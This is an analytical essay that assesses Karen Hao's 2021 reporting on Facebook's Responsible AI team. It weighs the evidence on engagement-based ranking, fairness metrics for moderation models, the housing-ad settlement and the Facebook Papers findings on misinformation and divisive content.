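# Karen Hao's 2021 investigation of Facebook's Responsible AI team

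## What did Hao investigate, and what did the article report?

Facebook's Responsible AI team was a central group that studied how the company's algorithms affected society. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, published in MIT Technology Review, Hao (2021) argued that Facebook had steered the team towards a single problem, algorithms that discriminate against groups of users, because progress there would help the company avoid regulation. Meanwhile, the models that decided what users saw kept promoting misinformation and extremism, and Facebook's leaders weakened or halted many attempts to address this because they would have slowed the company's growth.

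The team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy, which had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from their Facebook accounts to try to influence how they voted. The news added to fears that Facebook's algorithms were amplifying false news and hate speech, and that Russian hackers had exploited them in Trump's favor. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, began a round of public apologies. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI at the company, to start a team to examine what its algorithms were doing to society, an instruction Hao calls "a little vague".

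Many of those algorithms were machine-learning models. A machine-learning algorithm finds correlations in past data instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand, and the trained model applies those correlations to new cases. In Hao's example, an algorithm trained on records of ad clicks might find that women click on ads for yoga leggings more often than men, and the model will then show more of those ads to women. By 2018 Facebook was running thousands of models at once. Ranking models predicted how a user would react to an item, which helped determine which items came first. Content-moderation models searched for posts that broke or nearly broke the platform's rules.

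Facebook judged much of this by "engagement", which covers any use of the platform, including posting, commenting, liking, sharing, or just looking. One of its many measures was L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. L6/7 measures habit, and it can rise regardless of what people are reading. In *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis*, an interview soon after publication, Hao told Hickey that she was not sure Facebook still used L6/7, but that it certainly tracked likes, shares and comments.

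### How Hao reported the story

The reporting began in spring 2020, when Ari Entin, Facebook's communications director for AI, emailed Hao to ask if she wanted a deeper look at the company's AI work. She talked to several of its AI leaders and chose to focus on Quiñonero, and Entin agreed. Facebook had some reason to expect a friendly article, since a year earlier it had given the New York Times a series of interviews with Schroepfer and the paper had published a sympathetic profile.

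Hao then spent nine months on the story. She video-called Quiñonero regularly, with Entin also on the call, and interviewed Facebook executives, current and former employees, others in the industry and outside experts. Many would speak only anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. Facebook refused her an interview with Zuckerberg, but its spokespeople responded to some of her findings, and she printed their denials. She relied on earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and the New York Times for several episodes inside the company.

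The article's sourcing is uneven. Most of the insiders Hao quotes by name still worked at Facebook, and one of them, Quiñonero, spoke with a press officer on the line. Some of the most damaging details come from unnamed former employees, sometimes from only one person. This is normal for reporting on a secretive company, but it makes some parts of the article considerably harder to check than others.

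Hao wanted to know what the team was doing about hate and lies on the platform. By her account, whenever she raised the subject, Entin and Quiñonero dropped it or redirected her to AI bias. In Earwolf's *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), an episode of Adam Conover's podcast *Factually*, she said she had assumed that a team with such a name must be working on the algorithms that critics blamed for amplifying misinformation. She kept imagining what an ordinary person would guess that a "responsible AI team" did, and the guess never matched what the team told her. She said it is hard to identify something that is missing, and it took about eight months for it to "click" that her subject was the work the team did not do.

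This argument depends on what one expected the team to do. Hao conceded on the same podcast that Facebook had never really said this team worked on misinformation. The company had said it was building AI for that purpose, and a separate applied research team was building models to catch false posts. Her complaint was that Facebook talked about "our AI team" without specifying which one, and let listeners draw the wrong conclusion. The article therefore shows a mismatch between the team's name and its work, but not that Facebook broke a specific promise about the team. The article also explains the mismatch, and that explanation needs the most evidence.

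In Reboot's *Peeling Back the PR*, a later conversation about her work, Hao said that her writing has an argument behind it and that she does not consider herself neutral, though she strives to be fair. She had trained as a mechanical engineer and worked at a technology startup before becoming a journalist, and thought that good people in the industry often did harm because of the systems they worked in. The Facebook article is likewise hard on the company and fairly gentle with Quiñonero. MIT Technology Review made two corrections to the article, neither of which affected its main claims. One amended a line suggesting that Facebook's head of policy had used the team's bias-testing tool, and the other clarified when one of the team's directors had joined.

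### From ads to the news feed

Hao presents Quiñonero as the man who made Facebook an AI company and then had to make its AI less harmful. In March 2012 he was a manager at Microsoft Research in Britain, where his team used machine learning to get more people to click on ads in the search engine Bing. While visiting a friend at Facebook's headquarters, he watched an engineer working alone make a major change to the website, which would have required a lot of paperwork at Microsoft. He signed a job offer from Facebook within a week.

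Quiñonero describes the technical side in *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview. He joined the ads team in mid-2012, around the time Facebook went public. Revenue was flat, and better predictions of who would click on what were an obvious way to raise it. The existing system combined two simple methods. Hundreds of decision trees (branching series of questions about the user and the ad) sorted each case into categories, and a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability, used those categories to estimate the chance of a click. Quiñonero suspected that a neural network would do better, but it bothered him more that a new idea took six weeks to two months to reach users.

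He decided to reduce the delay. Engineers were running experiments on their own servers, could not easily reuse each other's work, and often repeated it without knowing. His team automated the steps and made every experiment visible to everyone, aiming to release new models every week. Hao reports that they reached this goal within a year. In summer 2013 the team began working with the people who ranked the news feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open Facebook.

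Ranking a feed works much like ranking ads. Models estimate the probability that a user will click on a post, comment on it or share it. Facebook gives each of these actions a weight and adds up the results:

value of a post = (weight of a click × probability of a click) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + (weight of a share × probability of a share) + …

Posts with higher values appear higher up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a click counts for 1 and a comment for 5. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 10% chance of a comment scores 0.7. A post with a 40% chance of a click but only a 2% chance of a comment scores 0.5 and ranks lower, although people are twice as likely to click on it. A formula like this has no term for accuracy. If Facebook wants accuracy to affect the ranking, it has to add a term for it or use another model.

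Quiñonero made models for this kind of ranking quick to build and easy to copy, but he did not invent the technique. He has said that the news feed and ads were already Facebook's two biggest uses of machine learning when he arrived, and Schroepfer told Higginbotham (2016), in *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever*, that the company had first tried the technique on the feed in 2006. Hao's article credits Quiñonero with "some of the first algorithms" for targeting users with content, which probably slightly overstates his role.

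That contribution grew with his next job. In December 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, to lead FAIR, a basic research lab. According to Hao, Quiñonero took charge of a sister group, Applied Machine Learning, three months later. Its job was to put AI into the company's products. (Higginbotham dates the group to September 2015; Hao's earlier date may be when Quiñonero was promoted.) Zuckerberg moved both groups next to his desk.

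Quiñonero's group built a platform called FBLearner Flow, on which engineers with little knowledge of AI could train a model and put it to use within days. Facebook explained the reasoning in *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, a May 2016 post on its engineering blog. The largest gains in accuracy had often come from quick experiments and tuning rather than from fundamentally different algorithms, and an engineer might need hundreds of attempts to find one improvement, so the platform had to make attempts quick and easy. By then, more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using it. They had trained over a million models, and the models in service were making more than six million predictions a second. Most of the million must have been experiments, since only thousands were running at any one time. The platform's uses included ranking the feed and filtering out offensive content.

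### How Facebook approved a new model

Facebook was developing so many models that it needed a routine for deciding which ones to release. Hao's description of this routine draws on Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018 and one of the few former insiders she names. A team first trained a model on FBLearner Flow, for example to change the order of posts or to catch more posts that broke the rules. It then tested the model on a small subset of users and measured changes in their likes, comments, shares and other signs of engagement. If engagement fell too much, the team discarded the model. Otherwise it released the model to everyone and kept monitoring engagement. Gade recalled that his engineers got an alert every few days because likes or comments were down, and then had to find the cause and work out whether any model needed retraining.

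The same test applied to moderation models. When such a model hides a post, its likes and comments are lost too, so a model that works would be expected to reduce engagement somewhat. Under the test, that loss counted against the model.

The article gives no figure for how large a drop in engagement was "too much", and it reads as though rejection were almost automatic. On the Earwolf podcast a month later, Hao described a looser rule. She said that more often than not, teams did drop a model that reduced engagement. But sometimes, when a model had done very well at reducing misinformation, people from several parts of the company would discuss whether the loss was worth it. Most of the time they decided it was not, and the team went back to look for a model with the same benefit and no loss. Facebook could therefore accept lower engagement in order to reduce misinformation, and sometimes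 did. Most of Hao's point still holds, because a model that lowered engagement needed someone to argue for it, while one that raised engagement could go straight through. Hao wrote that the process was unchanged in 2021. Gade had left the news feed job in 2018, so her claim about the later years must be based on what other people told her.

### The Society and AI Lab

Quiñonero founded the Society and AI Lab, or SAIL, in April 2018. It became Responsible AI in 2020, after merging with a group that worked on data privacy. He knew the recommendation algorithms as well as anyone at Facebook, and he had personal reasons to take the job. He had seen free speech suppressed while growing up in Morocco, and had joined Facebook when people credited social media with helping the Arab Spring uprisings. Cambridge Analytica shook his faith in the company, but he told Hao that he stayed because he thought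 he could do more good by helping to turn Facebook around than by leaving.

SAIL began with five people from different parts of the company. One of them, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of a tool for measuring bias in models, which the team later developed into Fairness Flow. A former leader in Facebook's AI organization, who sat in on some of the first meetings, remembered that the team also discussed a proposal to reduce polarization. The team would use sentiment analysis, a kind of machine learning that interprets opinions in text, to find comments that expressed extreme views. Facebook would hide these comments by default rather than delete them, and readers could choose to reveal them. This would reduce the number of people who saw the comments without stopping anyone from posting them. Hao does not report that Facebook ever built this system.

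The founders also discussed having SAIL start by writing guidelines for product teams. They hoped it would later become the company's central hub for evaluating AI projects, with the power to stop those that ignored the guidelines. This would have added a second approval step in which engagement was not the main test.

SAIL never got that power. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to win support or money for work that did not directly help Facebook grow, and some of the team's ideas would have worked against growth. The team received few resources, and many of its ideas "stayed largely academic". Although five people in their first months seldom change a company of that size, whatever its leaders want, the shortage seems to have depended on what the team proposed to do. More money and a bigger team arrived that autumn, after Zuckerberg met Quiñonero in September 2018 and made AI bias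 the priority.

### The last interview

Hao spoke to Quiñonero for the last time in February 2021, a month after rioters who believed that Trump had been robbed of the election, and who had organized partly on Facebook, stormed the US Capitol. Hao asked what role he thought Facebook had played and whether the riot changed his team's task. After a long pause, he talked about his recent work on diversity and inclusion among the AI teams. She asked again, and he said it was an extremely difficult question to ask him. Quiñonero left the company later that year, after almost a decade and with no new job to go to, as Paul reported for the website The Org.

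Hao asked why his team had not looked at changing the ranking models to limit misinformation and extremism. He said that was the job of other teams and that his own could not feasibly study everything. Hao writes that no team had such a mandate, and she had checked this against a list of initiatives from Facebook's press officers. On whether his team might take up the problem in future, he said only that this was going to be "the scope of these types of conversations".

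Near the end, Quiñonero argued that people unfairly blamed AI, and that they would post lies and hate speech, and the posts would spread, with or without it. Hao pressed him once more, asking whether he could really believe that the algorithms had done nothing to change the problem. She notes that he stuttered when he first said "I don't know", then repeated it in a firmer voice: "That's my honest answer. Honest to God. I don't know." He may have been sincere, or he may have been evading the question because Entin was listening.

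## Why did the team work on bias and not on misinformation?

Hao traces the team's priorities to a political dispute in 2018. On August 29, as the US midterm elections approached, Donald Trump and other Republican leaders stepped up their accusations that Facebook, Twitter and Google were biased against conservatives, and a Trump tweet spread the hashtag #StopTheBias. They complained in particular that Facebook's moderators enforced the rules more harshly against conservatives than against liberals, which Hao says was later debunked. On September 20, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the lab's founding in April and wanted to know what he had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the content-moderation models. From then on, bias was the team's top priority.

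According to Hao, the conservative campaign threatened Facebook's growth because it could drive away users and provoke a Republican-led government into regulating the company. Zuckerberg therefore wanted a way to answer the charge of bias, and a team that could measure bias in the moderation models gave him one.

### What is known about the meeting

The dates are firm, but Hao inferred the motive from them. In the Earwolf interview, she said that Facebook had never admitted that Zuckerberg raised anti-conservative bias at the meeting, but that to her the timing was "just so perfect". She remembered the gap as about a week, though the dates in her article are three weeks apart. Hao does not say in the article who described the meeting to her. She quotes Rachad Alao, the team's engineering director, as saying that the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the bias work, but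 he joined the team in April 2019, after the meeting.

The subject of the meeting is probably better evidence than its date. If Zuckerberg had been worried only about discrimination against women or minorities, advertising would have been the obvious place to start, because Facebook was already facing complaints there. A question about moderation models fits the Republican complaint better, but it doesn't prove the point, since moderation models had other known biases. Researchers at Jigsaw, for example, found that their model for detecting toxic comments was flagging harmless ones that contained words such as "gay" or "muslim". *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Facebook's approach to fairness, mentions this finding. Sixteen people at Facebook wrote it, including Quiñonero and his colleague Isabel Kloumann.

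Facebook denied that growth or the prospect of new laws motivated the bias work. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had created the team because "it was the right thing to do". That explains why Facebook founded the team in April, but not why bias took priority after September.

The bias work began before Trump's #StopTheBias campaign. Kloumann presented Fairness Flow, the team's tool for measuring bias, at Facebook's developer conference on May 2, 2018, as Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias* reported at the time. Facebook had used it to check how well its job recommendations served men, women, and people over and under 40. According to Digital Watch's *Facebook outlines its work on preventing bias in AI*, the company had already built the tool into its machine-learning platform and planned to apply it to every product. So the campaign can explain at most why the work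 grew so quickly that autumn.

Hao mentions other reasons for that growth. Schroepfer expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination soon. On the podcast, Hao added that the team's three subjects, fairness, privacy and transparency, were also themes of European data regulation, and she didn't think this was a coincidence. She said the team's members saw that tools built to respond to conservatives could also uncover racial and gender bias, and took the opportunity. Pressure from conservatives plausibly explains part of the growth, but Hao's reporting doesn't show how much.

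### The housing case

Facebook also had a legal reason to work on bias. It had faced complaints about discriminatory ads since 2016, according to Reuters (2022). In 2018, an official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed an administrative complaint, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department announces settlement with Meta, formerly Facebook* (2022). The department alleged that Facebook's algorithms inferred characteristics such as race from users' data and used them to decide who saw housing ads. The case was still open when Hao published her investigation.

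It ended in June 2022, when the Justice Department sued Meta (formerly Facebook) and settled the same day. This was the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. Under the other terms, listed on the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta stopped using one of its audience-selection tools for housing ads and built a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people who saw an ad more like the people eligible to see it.

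The system works with a measure called variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views|

The eligible shares are based on how many ads of any kind each group saw in the past 30 days. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but women get 60% of the views, the variance is 10%. To close the gap, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers.

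In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets, with court oversight through June 27, 2026. For example, among ads with more than 1,000 views, at least 91.7% had to have a variance by sex of no more than 10%, and at least 81% had to meet the same limit for estimated race. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, reported in its fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), that 95.1% of these ads met the limit for sex and 85.5% met it for estimated race from May to August 2024.

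Meta can meet the targets without more people hearing about housing. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. Variance fell, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement also counts views rather than people, so Meta could improve its score by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users. It could also "level down", reducing the better-served group's access without giving the other group any more. When the researchers instead divided an ad's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

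Hao accepted on the podcast that housing discrimination was a real problem, but she objected that Facebook could have worked on both bias and misinformation. The housing case gave the company a good reason to take bias seriously, but it concerned advertising, so it doesn't explain why Zuckerberg asked about moderation.

### What Fairness Flow measured

Facebook described the tool in *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021), published three weeks after Hao's article. Engineers supply a model's predictions, the correct answers and the group each person belongs to, such as an age group or gender. Fairness Flow then calculates the model's performance for each group. It can show that a group has too few examples in the data, or that the model systematically over- or underestimates something for that group.

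Fairness Flow also checks the people who label posts, because models learn from their decisions. It compares their labels with those of experts and uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate two causes of disagreement. Posts from one group may be harder to judge, or labelers may be holding that group to a different standard. Conservatives were accusing Facebook's moderators of the second.

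According to Hao, the tool came with four definitions of fairness, and engineers chose whichever suited their purpose. For instance, they could require a speech-recognition model to be equally accurate for all accents, or only to reach a minimum accuracy for each. The team wrote guidelines on which definition to use, but nobody enforced them. Facebook confirmed in its post that using the tool was "currently optional", though the company hoped to require fairness assessments eventually. Hao adds that pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth. A product team that looked for bias would be doing extra work that its bonuses did not reward.

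Bakalar and colleagues set out the reasoning in more detail, though without naming Fairness Flow. They distinguish the fairness of a product's goals, of the policies that put those goals into rules, and of the system that carries out the rules. Their measurements deal only with the last of these. Someone first has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and the system should then apply that judgment consistently. They give the example of a doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. The harm is smallest if the doctor treats everyone whose chance of having cancer is above a threshold:

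threshold = 1 / (1 + c), where c is the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a false alarm

With c = 4, the threshold is 20%. The doctor should use it for both men and women, even if cancer is more common in one group, as long as each kind of error is equally bad for both. For a spam filter, if wrongly removing a post counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam post, c is 0.1 and the threshold is about 91%.

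This is a sensible way to check a moderation model, but it is little help in deciding whether Facebook should rank posts by predicted engagement, which is a question about the product's goals. Ellery Roberts Biddle, of the nonprofit Ranking Digital Rights, made this point to Hao by asking whether recommending extremist groups would be fair if everyone got the recommendation. A model could predict equally well which men and which women would join such a group, so comparing its accuracy for the two would reveal no problem.

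### Two meanings of fairness

The bias work could also get in the way of work on misinformation, depending on what "fair" meant. Hao describes a case study in the tool's documentation about whether a misinformation detector was fair to conservatives and liberals. The team's answer was that the detector need not affect both sides equally. If one side posted more misinformation, as judged by public consensus, the detector should flag more of that side's posts. This is close to a rule of equal detection, under which the detector catches the same share of each group's false posts:

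P(flag | misinformation, group A) = P(flag | misinformation, group B)

Members of Joel Kaplan's policy team reportedly wanted equal impact instead, with the same share of all posts flagged in each group:

P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B)

Kaplan was Facebook's vice president for global public policy and its highest-ranking Republican. After Republicans began to complain of bias in 2016, his team started to review misinformation models by hand. According to a former researcher whose work went through these reviews, the team grouped users with largely conservative interests and checked how each model would affect their posts. The researcher said the team once blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation because it affected conservatives more. The model had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but the team would not allow its release until the researchers had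 removed the difference. The researcher told Hao that a model changed in this way "would have literally no impact on the actual problem".

In a hypothetical test of that claim, two groups of users, A and B, each post 1,000 items, and A posts twice as much misinformation as B. The detector catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 2% of accurate ones.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
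| False posts | 100 | 50 |
| False posts flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Accurate posts flagged | 18 | 19 |
| Total flags | 98 | 59 |

The detector makes errors at the same rates in both segments, so it passes the equal-detection test. It fails the equal-impact test only because A posts more falsehoods. Suppose engineers cut A's flags from 98 to 59, reducing correct and incorrect flags by the same proportion. About 48 of the remaining flags are correct, so detection in A drops from 80% to about 48%. Across both segments, the detector now catches 88 of the 150 false posts, down from 120. That is a serious loss, but the detector still has some effect.

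The loss is much larger if all the misinformation comes from A. The detector still flags 20 of B's posts by mistake, so A's flags must be cut to 20. About 16 of those are correct, and detection in A falls to about 16%. A more accurate detector would lose even more. One that never made a mistake would flag nothing in B, so under equal impact it would have to flag nothing in A either. The researcher's phrase "literally no impact" is exactly right only in that extreme case. Hao gives no figures for how anti-vaccine posts were split between conservatives and liberals, so the actual loss from the change is unknown.

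Engineers could instead keep A's flags as they are and flag more of B's posts. In the first version of the example, they would need to flag 39 more, but only 10 of B's false posts are still unflagged, so at least 29 of the newly flagged posts would be accurate.

Kaplan's policy team had reason to investigate when a model flagged one side's posts more often than the other's. Such a gap can mean that the labels are biased or that the model makes more mistakes with one side's posts, and people disagree about what counts as misinformation. But the team reportedly treated the gap itself as a fault to remove. Bakalar and colleagues reject that approach in their own example, a model that detects bullying. They say that removing an equal fraction of every group's posts, regardless of how much bullying each group engages in, is "not a viable approach".

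They do not fully endorse equal detection either, and prefer the same threshold of certainty for every group. In the invented example, 82% of the flags on A's posts are correct but only 68% of those on B's, because false posts are rarer in B. Equal error rates generally mean a stricter standard for the group that breaks the rules less. Equal error rates can also let people cheat by posting a lot of obvious harassment. The model would easily catch it, which would raise their group's detection rate and force the system to be more lenient with their other posts.

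The story of the blocked detector comes from one unnamed researcher. Hao says similar things happened "countless other times", and on the podcast she said the team building these models had trouble keeping staff because its work so often went unused. She also cites reports in the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times that policy executives had used worries about conservatives to weaken or stop other projects. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied there was a pattern, said the newspapers had mischaracterized individual instances, and would not comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

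Even if all the cases are reported accurately, Kaplan's team was responsible for them, not the Responsible AI team. Many also happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. Hao worries that the tool could make the same mistake routine if engineers used the policy team's definition, which they were free to do despite the written guidance against it.

### Was another team doing the work?

Quiñonero told Hao that limiting misinformation through ranking was the job of other teams, which was also the company's position. A spokesperson said Facebook spread this work among the teams that understood how ranking affected misinformation on their part of the platform. Schroepfer had earlier told Hao that he created a central Responsible AI team because Facebook set up dedicated teams for areas that were important, urgent and not well defined. As an area matured, he said, product teams took on more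 of the work.

Hao calls these answers opposites. They are compatible if Facebook thought work on misinformation was mature enough to leave mostly to product teams, but she quotes nobody at Facebook saying so. Misinformation also seems to meet Schroepfer's conditions for a central team at least as well as AI bias does.

Facebook had other people working on misinformation. In April 2019 Facebook's *Teaming Up Against False News* named a head of research for "News Feed Integrity" and mentioned a misinformation team. In March 2021 Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, wrote that more than 35,000 people worked on problems that included fake accounts, deceptive behavior and misleading content. His *How We're Tackling Misinformation Across Our Apps* explains that when one of more than 80 outside fact-checking organizations rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and added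 a warning. Facebook also reduced the distribution of pages, groups and websites that repeatedly shared misinformation.

Rosen also offered evidence that Facebook would give up some growth. In 2018 the company changed the news feed to favor posts from friends and family, and the time people spent on Facebook fell by about 5% that quarter. The loss seems real, but the stated purpose of the change was to show people more meaningful posts, not to improve accuracy.

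Hao's finding that no team had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation is therefore too strong if taken literally. Several teams evidently worked on demoting false posts, which changes their ranking. But this demotion works only after a fact-checker or a model has identified a post. Until then, the ranking models score it like any other post and move it up if they predict that people will react to it.

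Zuckerberg's own plan had the same limit. Two months after he met Quiñonero, he published a note with a chart showing that posts drew more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. He proposed using AI to detect this "borderline" content and rank it lower. Hao objects that a model may need thousands or even millions of examples to learn a new kind of falsehood, so some posts will always spread before it can recognize them.

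Hao's narrower claim, that no team was responsible for changing what the ranking models were optimized for, is better supported. Her evidence is the press officers' list of projects, which may be incomplete. But Facebook had strong reason to name such a team if one existed, and it told her instead that the work was spread across teams.

Some employees did propose such changes. In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force on polarization, which suggested recommending a wider range of groups to users. Facebook did not adopt most of its proposals, and the task force disbanded. A former AI researcher told Hao that his team had wanted the ranking models to optimize for more than engagement for users who showed signs of depression. A Facebook spokesperson said she could not find documentation of that proposal.

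## Does ranking by engagement spread misinformation and division?

Hao wrote that models that maximize engagement "also favor controversy, misinformation, and extremism" and make users more polarized over time. This combines three claims: that false or inflammatory posts attract more engagement than other posts, that ranking by engagement therefore shows them to more people, and that people who see them become more polarized. Each could be true without the next. Facebook might keep outrageous posts out of people's feeds even though people react strongly to them, or people might see many such posts and not change their minds.

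Researchers also use "polarization" in two senses. Issue polarization is growing distance between people's opinions, and affective polarization is growing hostility between political camps. Hao's most important source on this point described changes in opinion, while most of the later experiments measured hostility.

### What people react to

Zuckerberg's 2018 chart showed engagement rising as posts approached the limit of what Facebook's rules allowed. Hao read this as an admission that the algorithms reward inflammatory content, but the curve would look the same if people found such posts more interesting and the algorithms did nothing to promote them.

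Suppose 10,000 people see a mild post and another 10,000 see a borderline one. If 2% react to the mild post and 4% to the borderline one, the posts get 200 and 400 reactions, and the difference comes entirely from human taste. The totals would be the same if 2% reacted to each post but the ranking model showed the borderline one to 20,000 people, and then the difference would come entirely from ranking. Even comparing reactions per view wouldn't fully separate the two effects, because a ranking model shows posts to the users it predicts will react.

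The same problem affects a New York University study that Hao cites. It found that among the Facebook pages of partisan publishers, those that regularly posted political misinformation got the most engagement before the 2020 election and the Capitol riot. The researchers measured engagement, not how many people saw the posts, so the result could mean that these pages had keener followers or that Facebook showed their posts more widely. The study also compares publishers rather than individual posts, and pages that often post falsehoods may be livelier in other ways.

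There is better evidence that hostility attracts engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which sensational, moralizing, "toxic" and hostile posts got more engagement, including a field experiment that supported a causal link for toxic posts. But in an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts drew more than other posts (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*).

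The main question is whether Facebook's ranking shows people more material that provokes outrage than they would otherwise see. Tabloids and talk radio also profit from outrage, which is a good reason to think the taste for it is older than machine learning. That doesn't show the ranking models are harmless, though, since a tabloid editor who puts a scandal on the front page is also choosing what to promote.

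### What the ranking models promote

If inflammatory posts attract reactions, a model that ranks by predicted reactions will tend to promote them. It is unclear how strong this effect is and whether Facebook's other models cancel it.

Hao cites a 2016 internal presentation in which the Facebook researcher Monica Lee said the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), the presentation also reported extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. The 64% figure is good evidence that Facebook was leading people to extremist groups, but weaker evidence that its tools favored those groups over others. If recommendations also produced 64% of joins to gardening groups, the tools were promoting groups in general, and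 some of the people who joined extremist groups would have found one without help. The figure also covers only group recommendations, not how the news feed ranks posts.

Much better evidence about the feed appeared six months after Hao's article. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied a large collection of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal began reporting on them in September 2021, and other news organizations followed in October, calling the documents the Facebook Papers.

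Several of the documents concerned the January 2018 change that favored posts from friends and family, which Rosen had cited as proof that Facebook would give up growth. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and Facebook feared that users might eventually leave. It therefore designed the new ranking to increase "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Internally, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved. Before that adjustment, a post with no likes and 20 significant comments, even insulting ones, would score 600 points, while a post with only 500 likes would score 500.

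The change had some good effects. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But the company's data scientists concluded that the weight given to reshares was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and politicians also adapted. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive things his site produced were the ones that spread. He had a commercial interest in the ranking, but political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One party in Poland estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

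Facebook also tested removing part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test. By her account, he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This supports Hao, because a term in the ranking formula was spreading falsehoods and Zuckerberg limited the remedy to protect engagement. But he also accepted the remedy for some subjects.

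Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported a similar pattern with emoji reactions for the Washington Post. From 2017, Facebook's ranking gave each emoji reaction the weight of five likes. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. After rejecting several proposals, Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

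Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's emphasis on anger, since all five new emoji had the same weight. The objection is reasonable. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at five points each, anger added about 2 billion points and love 55 billion. Facebook rewarded anger no more than other emotions, but it kept rewarding anger after its own researchers had linked it to bad content. The size of the improvement is unclear because the Post gives no figures for it and Facebook changed other weights around the same time.

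The documents also revealed a weakness in Zuckerberg's plan to rank borderline posts lower. The average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. A demotion might halve a post's score, but half a billion was still far more than enough to put it at the top of the feed.

Facebook publicly answered that any system of this kind has side effects. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would exploit "any optimization", and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce the damage. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. But Backstrom conceded to Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook now thought the harms of using engagement to rank political posts outweighed the benefits, and so in August 2021 it had begun expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments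 and shares on those posts.

People would not necessarily see less misinformation if Facebook stopped ranking posts altogether. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

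The second half of that result may not be typical. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had emergency measures in force around the election to limit misinformation. Measures that pushed dubious posts down the ranked feed would have made the ranking algorithm look better than it usually was, and would have done less for people with chronological feeds. The objection doesn't affect the finding on incivility in the same way. If the measures also reduced uncivil posts, the usual difference between the two feeds would be larger.

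An earlier internal test also made the unranked feed look unattractive. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported that in February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement fell, and people hid 50% more posts, but Facebook earned more from those users as they scrolled. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) took this as evidence against the usual criticism of algorithms. The test is certainly evidence that ranking removes things people don't want, but turning ranking off is not the only alternative to ranking by engagement. Facebook could keep the predictions and change the weights, as it did with the angry emoji.

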